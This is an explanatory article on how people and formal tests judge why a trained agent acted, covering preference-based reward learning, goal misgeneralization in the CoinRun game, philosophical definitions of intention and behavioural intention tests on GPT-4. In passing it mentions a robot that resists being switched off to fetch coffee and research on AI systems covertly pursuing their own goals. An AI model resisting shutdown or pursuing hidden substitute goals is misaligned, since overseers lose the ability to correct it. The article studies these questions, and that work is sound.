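# Judging why an agent acted, and learning rewards from those judgements

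## How an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situations it meets next, and the training algorithm receives a number, the reward, for the results. Such agents play video games, steer robots and, as language models, carry out tasks that take many steps. Training strengthens whatever behaviour collects reward. That behaviour may be exactly what the designer wanted but depend on something unintended, such as a feature that happened to accompany the goal in every training example. People therefore try to judge why an agent acted, either by watching it or by reading an account of its choices, and some training methods use these judgements as the reward.

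An agent's reason for acting is the outcome or feature on which its choice depends. The agent would choose differently if the feature were changed or the outcome were guaranteed in advance. An agent can have a reason in this sense without deliberating or feeling anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal test based on this idea. The intended reason is the one the designer wanted the agent to act on.

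### Policies, trajectories and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. In one line:

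M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) the reward. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. A trajectory is the record of situations and actions in one run, or in a segment of one: τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The discounted return adds up the rewards along it:

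G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 contributes 9.05 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps and 3.68 if it arrives after 1,000. Training is a search for a policy with a high average return. The return depends only on the trajectory, so two policies that produce the same trajectories have the same return, even if their choices depend on different features.

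### Learning a reward from comparisons

A designer can write a reward function by hand when a program can easily detect success. This is much harder for tasks such as clearing a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pieces of behaviour, and trained a reward model, a reward function learned from human judgements. In each cycle, the current policy, which is random at first, produces trajectories. An evaluator, the person who watches and judges the agent, sees two short segments and records which is better as a preference label. An algorithm fits the reward model to the labels collected so far, and ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy against the reward model.

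In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and the researchers excluded the pairs they declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

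To get from labels to rewards, the method needs an assumption about how an evaluator chooses. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, which works much as Elo ratings do in chess. If the reward model assigns the two segments returns of G₁ and G₂, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

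If two segments have returns of 3 and 1, the difference is 2, and the probability that the evaluator prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. The labels therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards over a clip without discounting, and normalised the learned rewards to an average of zero.

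Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives the actual labels a high probability. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the evaluator preferred the first segment and 2.13 if she preferred the second, so a surprising label changes the model much more than an expected one. People also make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95.

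The data for this fit are pairs of clips and the choices between them. The evaluator's reason for a choice does not enter.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration of an agent doing the right thing for the wrong reason comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. The agent controls a figure that starts at the far left of the level. A single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the figure hits an obstacle or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps, and only the coin yields a reward.

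In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game for 200 million steps, until it reached the coin reliably. For the test, they moved the coin to random places within the figure's reach and changed nothing else. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran or jumped past the coin to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues published a revised version in 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presented these results as the first explicit demonstrations of the failure in deep reinforcement learning. The network was small and took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the case is now a historical one. Later work, such as Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation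 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines which goals agents acquire from which training.

In the training levels, the right-hand end was a spurious correlate of the coin, meaning a feature that accompanies the intended goal in the training data but is not part of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two older examples from image classification. A program for telling wolves from huskies responded to snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A skin-cancer program was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

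Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To separate it from incompetence, Koch and colleagues counted the CoinRun runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Only the second group shows goal misgeneralization. It also differs from exploiting a flawed reward function, because an agent that does so scores well on that function, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct one. Shah and colleagues give a starker example, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative rewards, even though its observations included those rewards.

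Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the CoinRun agent's training and tested the result on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude program that only moves right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%. (These figures are not comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who used another baseline.) The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the result doesn't show that it wanted the coin and was merely bad at getting it. In one run it jumped up and down endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own remedy and had some interest in a poor result for the ordinary agent, but Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a cleaner test and a different training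 algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward, averaged over ten training runs, hardly changed, which is hard to explain if it had been steering towards the coin.

The agent was not after the coin, but its actual goal was still unclear. The network in the original experiment had two outputs, the policy and a critic. The critic estimates the return still to come, and training uses this estimate to correct the policy. On 950 images from various stages of the levels, Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level and that a visible coin made no significant difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the wall had been the goal, the agent should have stopped there. It went through in all 114 runs in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.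 "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "reach the wall", and the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, went further and suggested that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. They let a CoinRun agent hand over to an expert policy when it was uncertain, and ran it on 1,000 levels. It called the expert most often at the right-hand wall, where there was no coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unfamiliar place. They also trained a separate controller to decide when to call the expert. When the controller saw the raw picture, it called on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never with it absent. When it saw only the agent's internal representation, it called on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4%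 with it absent, and tended to call near ledges. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a different trained agent, and maps of what influenced the critic in the original experiment occasionally highlighted the coin.

The 200 million steps of correct reward did not fix this because going right and going for the coin led to the same reward in every training level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that such levels never give a training signal against the substitute goal. That signal comes only from distinguishing situations, in which the intended reason and its rival lead to different behaviour. A few of these may not be enough. If returns run from 0 to 1 and one level in a thousand distinguishes the goals, a policy that follows the substitute everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average, so training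 that stops slightly short of the best possible policy can leave it in place. Their theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, modest variety helped a good deal. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin to the end less often as the share rose. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

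### The agent, the evaluator and the reward model

CoinRun's designers wrote its reward by hand. Suppose instead that an evaluator compares clips of the game and a reward model learns from her labels. We can then look for a reason in the agent, the evaluator or the reward model, and "reason" means something slightly different for each. The agent's reason is the feature or outcome that its choice of action depends on. The evaluator's reason is whatever about the clips makes her prefer one to the other. The reward model doesn't act or prefer anything, but its outputs depend on certain features of what it scores. Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right. On an ordinary level, where the coin is at the right-hand end, an onlooker would see the agent run right and take the coin in every case.

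In a variant of the published experiment, the problem is the agent's reason for acting. The evaluator prefers clips in which the figure takes the coin, and she prefers them because it takes the coin. She has seen clips with coins in many places, and the reward model fitted to her labels gives a high reward only for touching the coin. However, the policy trains only on levels with the coin at the far right, and it learns to move right. Better labels would not help, because the reward is already correct, but the agent needs to train on levels with the coin in other places.

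Suppose the fault is in the evaluator, who has misunderstood the game and prefers whichever clip shows the level ending without a death. Before the time limit, only touching the coin ends the level that way, so her labels are the same as those of a person who wants the coin, wherever it lies. A reward model that scores single pictures from varied levels will learn to rely on the figure touching the coin, and an agent trained on the same variety of levels will go for the coin. The reward model and the agent are both right, so her mistake stays hidden until the designer adds, say, a door that also ends the level, and her next labels favour the door.

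The reward model can fail on its own if the evaluator, who this time does want the coin, labels only clips from ordinary levels. One candidate model rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the right-hand wall. Both give the better clip a return of 3 and the worse clip 1, so both predict her label with probability 0.88, and more labels of this kind cannot separate them. If fitting produces the wall model, it will misjudge an agent that has learned to go for the coin by training on the game's own reward in levels with scattered coins. In a level with the coin in the middle, this agent takes it, while another runs past it to the wall. The evaluator prefers the clip with the coin, but the reward model gives that clip a return of 1 and the other 3, so it assigns her choice a probability of only 0.12. Training the good agent further on this reward model would teach it to ignore the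 coin.

Armstrong and colleagues encountered a version of this ambiguity in practice. Their algorithm compared pictures from the ordinary levels, labelled by whether they had earned a reward, with unlabelled pictures from 50 levels with a displaced coin. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for taking the coin. A person could pick the correct one by choosing between two images. The agent trained on the chosen function took the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covers one game.

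## What it means for an artificial agent to act for a reason

When people explain why someone did something, they usually mention what that person wanted and believed. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives the standard analysis of such explanations. On this account, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that the switch will do it. If the light also alerts a prowler he doesn't know about, his reason explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler.

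A person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. In one of Davidson's later examples, a cook wants to improve a stew and believes that sage would do it, but the sage goes in because something joggles his hand. He has the desire and the belief, and he adds the sage, but he doesn't add it because of them. Davidson argued that "because" here refers to a causal connection. Many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that view.

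However, a reason can also cause an act in the wrong way. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains, and Davidson discussed two of them in "Freedom to Act" (1973). In the first, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The killer's want and belief caused the death, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. One possible fix is to require that events roughly follow the killer's plan. This does not help with the second case, where the deviation occurs inside the person. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slackens, although he never chose to let go. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action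 if they are to be the reasons for it. In "Intending" (1978) he could say only that they must cause it "in the right way", and he called the resulting account incomplete and unsatisfactory.

A trained agent raises a similar difficulty, because its history of rewards can look like a reason. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the philosopher Duff's legal definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that an agent rewarded for a result could count as wanting it, and that something like the belief appears when training makes the successful action more probable, though it acknowledges that this may stretch "belief" too far. The CoinRun agent that ran past displaced coins fits this description, because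 moving right had led it to the coin in training. That training explains how the agent acquired the habit of moving right, but not what its later choices depended on.

### Making the outcome certain

Ward and colleagues define intention by what the agent would prefer if it were going to get the outcome anyway, rather than by tracing the causes of its action. In their first version, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow without water.

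The definition separates the outcomes an agent intends from the side-effects it foresees. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and the car is worth nothing to him. Starting the fire gains him 6, and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were going to get the payment whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 6, so he started the fire for the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed whatever he did, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The law sometimes uses a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side-effects of what a person directly intends. Ward and colleagues exclude indirect intent but include the means to an end. A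 robot that must resist being switched off to fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if nobody could switch it off.

This first version has a problem with agents who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. She would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which does not matter to her. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the money is worth 6, donating gives her a net gain of 12 − 6 = 6. If she were certain to get one benefit anyway, keeping the money would give her a gain of only 4, so she would still donate for the other two. The first version would therefore imply that she intended none of the three.

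The second version applies the test to sets of outcomes. If two of the benefits were certain, keeping the money would be worth 8, which is more than 6, so that pair passes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes and no smaller part of that set would pass. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair. Adding the newsletter to a pair that passes gives a larger set that also passes, but the newsletter doesn't count as intended, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

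The third version deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lead submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal does not arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy wanted this result, but his signal had no influence on it. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the same condition to circumstances as to outcomes, and count only the circumstances in which making the outcome certain affects the comparison.

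### An earlier definition

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which already uses minimal sets and illustrates them with an example. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either one alone were certain to die anyway, so a test of one outcome at a time would imply that he intended neither death.

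Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also made explicit that an agent's reason for acting depends on what it would otherwise have done. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3 and the effort costs 1, so the job is worth 7. If the alternative is no job, worth 0, adding either benefit alone would leave that alternative worth less than 7, but adding both would raise it to 8, so he intended both. If the alternative is another job with the same pay and effort, which would please his parents (worth 2) but not impress his girlfriend, that job is worth 6. Adding the benefit of impressing her would raise it to 9, so on this comparison he intended only to impress her. Ward and colleagues likewise compare the agent's policy with a reference set of policies it could have followed instead.

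The two definitions differ on which result of a choice the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the variables that the agent meant to affect, then select the best result it considered possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best result may be one that the agent cannot influence. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the sleeping user's viewing is intended, while the viewing that the recommendations produce is unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledged a related weakness, noting that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize but does not intend to.

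Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on how finely the description divides events. In a variant of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the description treats the collision and the man's death as separate variables, the person intended the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, she intended the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence, and think the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death.

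### From beliefs to behaviour

Ward and colleagues make their definition exact using structural causal influence models. Such a model is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable can affect another. One variable is the agent's decision, others measure how good the result is for the agent (its utility), and the rest describe the world. Every variable except the decision has a rule that computes its value from chance and the variables with arrows into it, and the agent's policy is the rule for the decision. In the garage case, arrows run from Bob's decision to the payment and to the car, but only the payment has an arrow to his utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome's variable lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram alone rules out the car as something Bob intends.

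To make an outcome certain, one replaces the rule for its variable with a fixed value. If the agent follows the policy π, it intended the outcomes in a minimal set Y if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed]

Here E[U] is the expected utility, and "with Y fixed" means that the outcomes in Y keep the values they would have had under π. For Bob's payment the inequality is 6 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the car it is 6 ≤ 0, which is false. (The full definition fixes the outcomes only in certain circumstances, as the spy requires.)

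The diagram can represent the world as the agent believes it to be. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and also Ward and colleagues, discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in which another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so in a diagram of his beliefs, hitting the pedestrian does not further his plan. He therefore did not intend this death, although he wanted his uncle dead and killed him.

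A trained network's beliefs are difficult to examine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version in which the diagram describes the world as it is. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have changed it, the agent intended that outcome. The observer does not need to know the agent's utility.

A theorem connects the two versions. It assumes that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest possible expected utility under any intervention on its world, and that it prefers its policy to the alternative only if the policy is strictly better. Suppose the agent switches from π to π′ when the observer fixes the outcomes in Y at the values they had under π. π is still worth as much as before, and an optimal agent would not switch to something worse, so π′ must now be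 worth at least as much as π, which is the inequality above. In the other direction, if the inequality holds strictly, π is no longer the best policy and an optimal agent must drop it. If the two sides are equal, the agent drops π because of the second assumption.

The theorem's weak point is that it assumes robust optimality, with no margin of error for agents that are only nearly optimal. The CoinRun agent that jumped endlessly against a wall was certainly not optimal in every altered level. Davidson's climber shows how the behavioural test can go wrong. If the other man's weight were sure to come off the rope anyway, the unnerving thought would not arise and the climber would keep his hold. Because his behaviour changes when the outcome is certain, the test, applied mechanically, implies that he let go in order to lose the weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by saying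 that an action is intentional only if the agent could have done something else, and that the climber at that moment could not. But someone then has to judge whether he had an alternative, because behaviour alone does not settle that.

### CoinRun and a word game

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to both kinds of CoinRun agent. The agent trained with the coin in a fixed place keeps going to the end of the level even if the coin is directly in front of it. By this test, it was not going right in order to get the coin, although strictly the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. The coin could still be one of several reasons, like the tax deduction in Alice's case, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice. The agent trained with coins in varied places takes a coin in front of it instead of going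 to the end, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

A coin within easy reach is still not quite guaranteed. Taking the coin also ends the level in the standard game, so the second agent could not have gone on to the right-hand end afterwards. That it goes to coins wherever they lie is better evidence that it acts to get them. A stricter test would credit the agent with the coin at the start and let the level run on, but a network that sees only the picture on the screen could not detect this. The test works only if the agent can detect that the outcome is certain, which is part of what Ward and colleagues assume when they require the observer and the agent to share a causal model of the environment.

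For language models, the observer can make an outcome certain by writing it into the conversation. In a demonstration published in 2024, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a great choice and stopped hinting. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it went on hinting at the banana. The apple version matters because almost any change of wording can change a language model's reply, and it shows that naming just any fruit does not stop the hints. In a further version, the instruction added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, towards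 "banana", as one would expect if the first word was a means to the second. (It also wrote out reasoning to this effect, but whether such reasoning is reliable is a separate question.)

The instruction gave GPT-4 its goal in these dialogues, so they show that the test can recover a known goal. In another dialogue, with no such instruction, a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 urged the user to call the emergency services and warned against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. They counted a change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy, and they admit that it is unclear how far terms such as "agent" and "policy" fit a language model. They argue, but do not prove, that the theorem approximately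 applies because GPT-4 adapts to so many tasks that it is approximately robustly optimal.

In their last dialogue, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a text with dangerous content, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to do what the text described, and named the subject, GPT-4 refused. It would not translate the text once the user had the knowledge, so on a naive reading it had first done so in order to give him that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with its dangerous subject until the user named it, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs about the situation. Like Chisholm's driver, who did not know whom he was hitting, it would then not have intended to pass on the knowledge. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding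 harm. The added sentence would then have changed its goal, and the original translation may have been intentional.

In both explanations, the sentence did more than make an outcome certain. A natural check would be to name the subject without claiming to know anything about it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the refusal would be no evidence about what it had been trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. An observer explaining an animal's behaviour can usually assume its drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and work out what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

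### The objection from anthropomorphism

Talk of intentions may seem misplaced for software. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, for example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means interpreting something as if it were a rational agent. It does no harm with phones because nobody takes it literally, but people are more likely to forget that it is a figure of speech when they talk to a fluent language model. Shanahan argued that the model itself only computes which words are likely to come next.

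Ward and colleagues cite this warning and reply that their test needs only behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise calls their definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The reply is good for narrow claims. "The agent went right in order to get the coin" becomes a prediction about what the agent will do when the coin moves, and the prediction can fail, as it did in CoinRun. The reply is less complete for language models. The behavioural version matches the subjective one only under the theorem's assumptions. To interpret the failed translation test, Ward and colleagues also had to ask what GPT-4 took the text to be about, which is a question about the beliefs their definition had left out.

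Shanahan's position is also less restrictive than the objection suggests, since the 2022 paper did not rule out, in principle, describing such systems in terms of beliefs and intentions. Shanahan (2024) explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the point was about how to use such words appropriately. The word "belief" is normally used for creatures that investigate things and change their behaviour in response to what they find. Less caution is needed as a system gains vision, tools and a real or simulated body. An agent that acts in an environment, even a game character, is in this respect a better candidate for such a description than a program that only chats, though Shanahan was writing about systems built on language models.

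Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further and denies that reasons guide a language model's outputs at all. On this view, a mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs fully describes the model, its apparent intentionality is derived from elsewhere, and appealing to the intentional stance does not change that. Keshet's subject is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires commitments that the agent owns. The CoinRun test checks only whether an agent's mapping from pictures to actions depends on where the coin is, not whether the agent owns any commitments. The two views therefore conflict only if someone blames or praises the agent because it passed the test. Passing would not be evidence of consciousness either; *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers even competent human-like language insufficient for that.

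The more practical risk is poor evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and lacked a strong theoretical framework. An exact definition of intention helps with the lack of theory but does little about the reliance on anecdote, and a handful of dialogues about a banana is still close to anecdote.

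## How people infer an agent's reason from its behaviour

To apply Ward and colleagues' test, an observer must be able to change the agent's situation and see whether its behaviour changes. An evaluator who watches clips usually can't do this, so she has to infer the agent's probable goal from its actions. People constantly make such inferences about each other, and inverse planning, a mathematical model from cognitive science, predicts them well in simple settings.

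### Inverse planning

Inverse planning is the reverse of planning: it infers an agent's goal from its actions. The observer assumes that the agent acts roughly rationally, estimates how likely each action would be under each possible goal, and comes to favour the goals that make the observed actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) made this idea precise in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and compared it with human judgements.

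Let Q(s, a; g) be the value of action a in state s to an agent with goal g. In a maze, this is minus the expected cost of the rest of the journey if the agent starts with that action. The model assumes that the agent chooses the action with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; g))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. This rule is known as a softmax. It makes better actions more likely but no action impossible. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it hardly ever makes a mistake. With only two actions, the softmax has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of how evaluators choose between clips.

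Bayes' rule then gives the observer's belief about the goal after n steps:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The prior, P(g), is her belief before she sees anything. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so she divides the results by their sum to make the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent can go left or right and wants either A or B, which the observer considers equally likely. Going left is worth 1 to an agent that wants A and 0 to one that wants B, and going right is worth the reverse. If β is 2, an agent that wants A goes left with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1) = 0.88, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.12. The agent goes left, so the observer's belief that it wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If it faces the same kind of choice and goes left again, her belief rises to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. An observer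 who thought the agent less reliable, with β = 0.5, would reach only 0.62 and then 0.73. A step equally likely under both goals would leave either observer's belief unchanged.

### Three experiments with mazes

In their experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and told them it was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of the dot heading to one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

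Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a direct route to goal B. If the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps led equally towards both. They were evidently considering what the dot would have done if it had wanted B. If the dot then turned clearly towards B, participants switched to favouring B.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four complete journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table shows how well each correlates with the human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

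| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: the last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single version did best in every experiment, so people seem to consider different kinds of goals in different tasks. In the third experiment, people concluded that the dot meant to visit a certain square if it made a long detour through it, and they were more confident if it did so from several starting points. The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because all the models make similar predictions for most of the animations and differ only on a few, such as those with the gap.

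These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's answers, not how often those answers are right. Participants also had a good deal of help, because they knew that the dot was an intelligent being and, in the first two experiments, which goals it might have. Their trust in its rationality was easy to shift. The best-fitting β was 2.0 in the first experiment but only 0.5 in the second, where the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. Baker and colleagues suspect that this sentence made people assume a more erratic agent, though judging in hindsight may also have been harder.

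### Costs as well as rewards

In these mazes, the model assumed that travelling the same distance took every dot the same effort. In everyday life, effort differs between people and situations, and observers allow for this. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children assume that others choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. The theory is "naïve" because it describes how ordinary people think others act, which may differ from how they really act.

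An observer learns more about what someone wants from an action that takes a lot of effort than from an easy one. Suppose the observer knows only that an orange is worth between 0 and 10 units of effort to a person, with every value equally likely. If she gets it with 1 unit of effort, it must be worth between 1 and 10 to her, or 5.5 on average. If she climbs a shelf for it, which takes 8 units, it must be worth at least 8, or 9 on average. With refusals, the observer learns more when the action is easy. If she won't put in 1 unit of effort, the orange is worth less than 1 to her, but if she won't put in 8, it could be worth anything from 0 to 8.

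In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies. It took the crackers when both were equally near, and the cookies when the cookies were nearer. Although it had chosen each once, the children judged that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

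Observers who assume that an agent acts efficiently can also infer facts about its surroundings. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) describes infants who see a figure jump on its way to an object while a screen hides the middle of its path. The infants infer that an obstacle is behind the screen. Shu and colleagues turned such studies into a test for computer programs. A program with built-in inverse planning and physics simulation performed better in new situations than a neural network that had learned from examples.

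Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people by default treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards, and consider that someone might enjoy the action itself only when this explanation fails. This habit would mislead someone watching the CoinRun agent on an ordinary level. The agent jumps over obstacle after obstacle and ends up at the coin, so it seems to go to great trouble for something it badly wants. But jumping has no cost for the agent, and it is only moving right.

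### False beliefs and temptation

A person who acts on a mistaken belief or gives in to temptation can look as if she wanted the result. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats every departure from rationality as random error would conclude that this person prefers to smoke.

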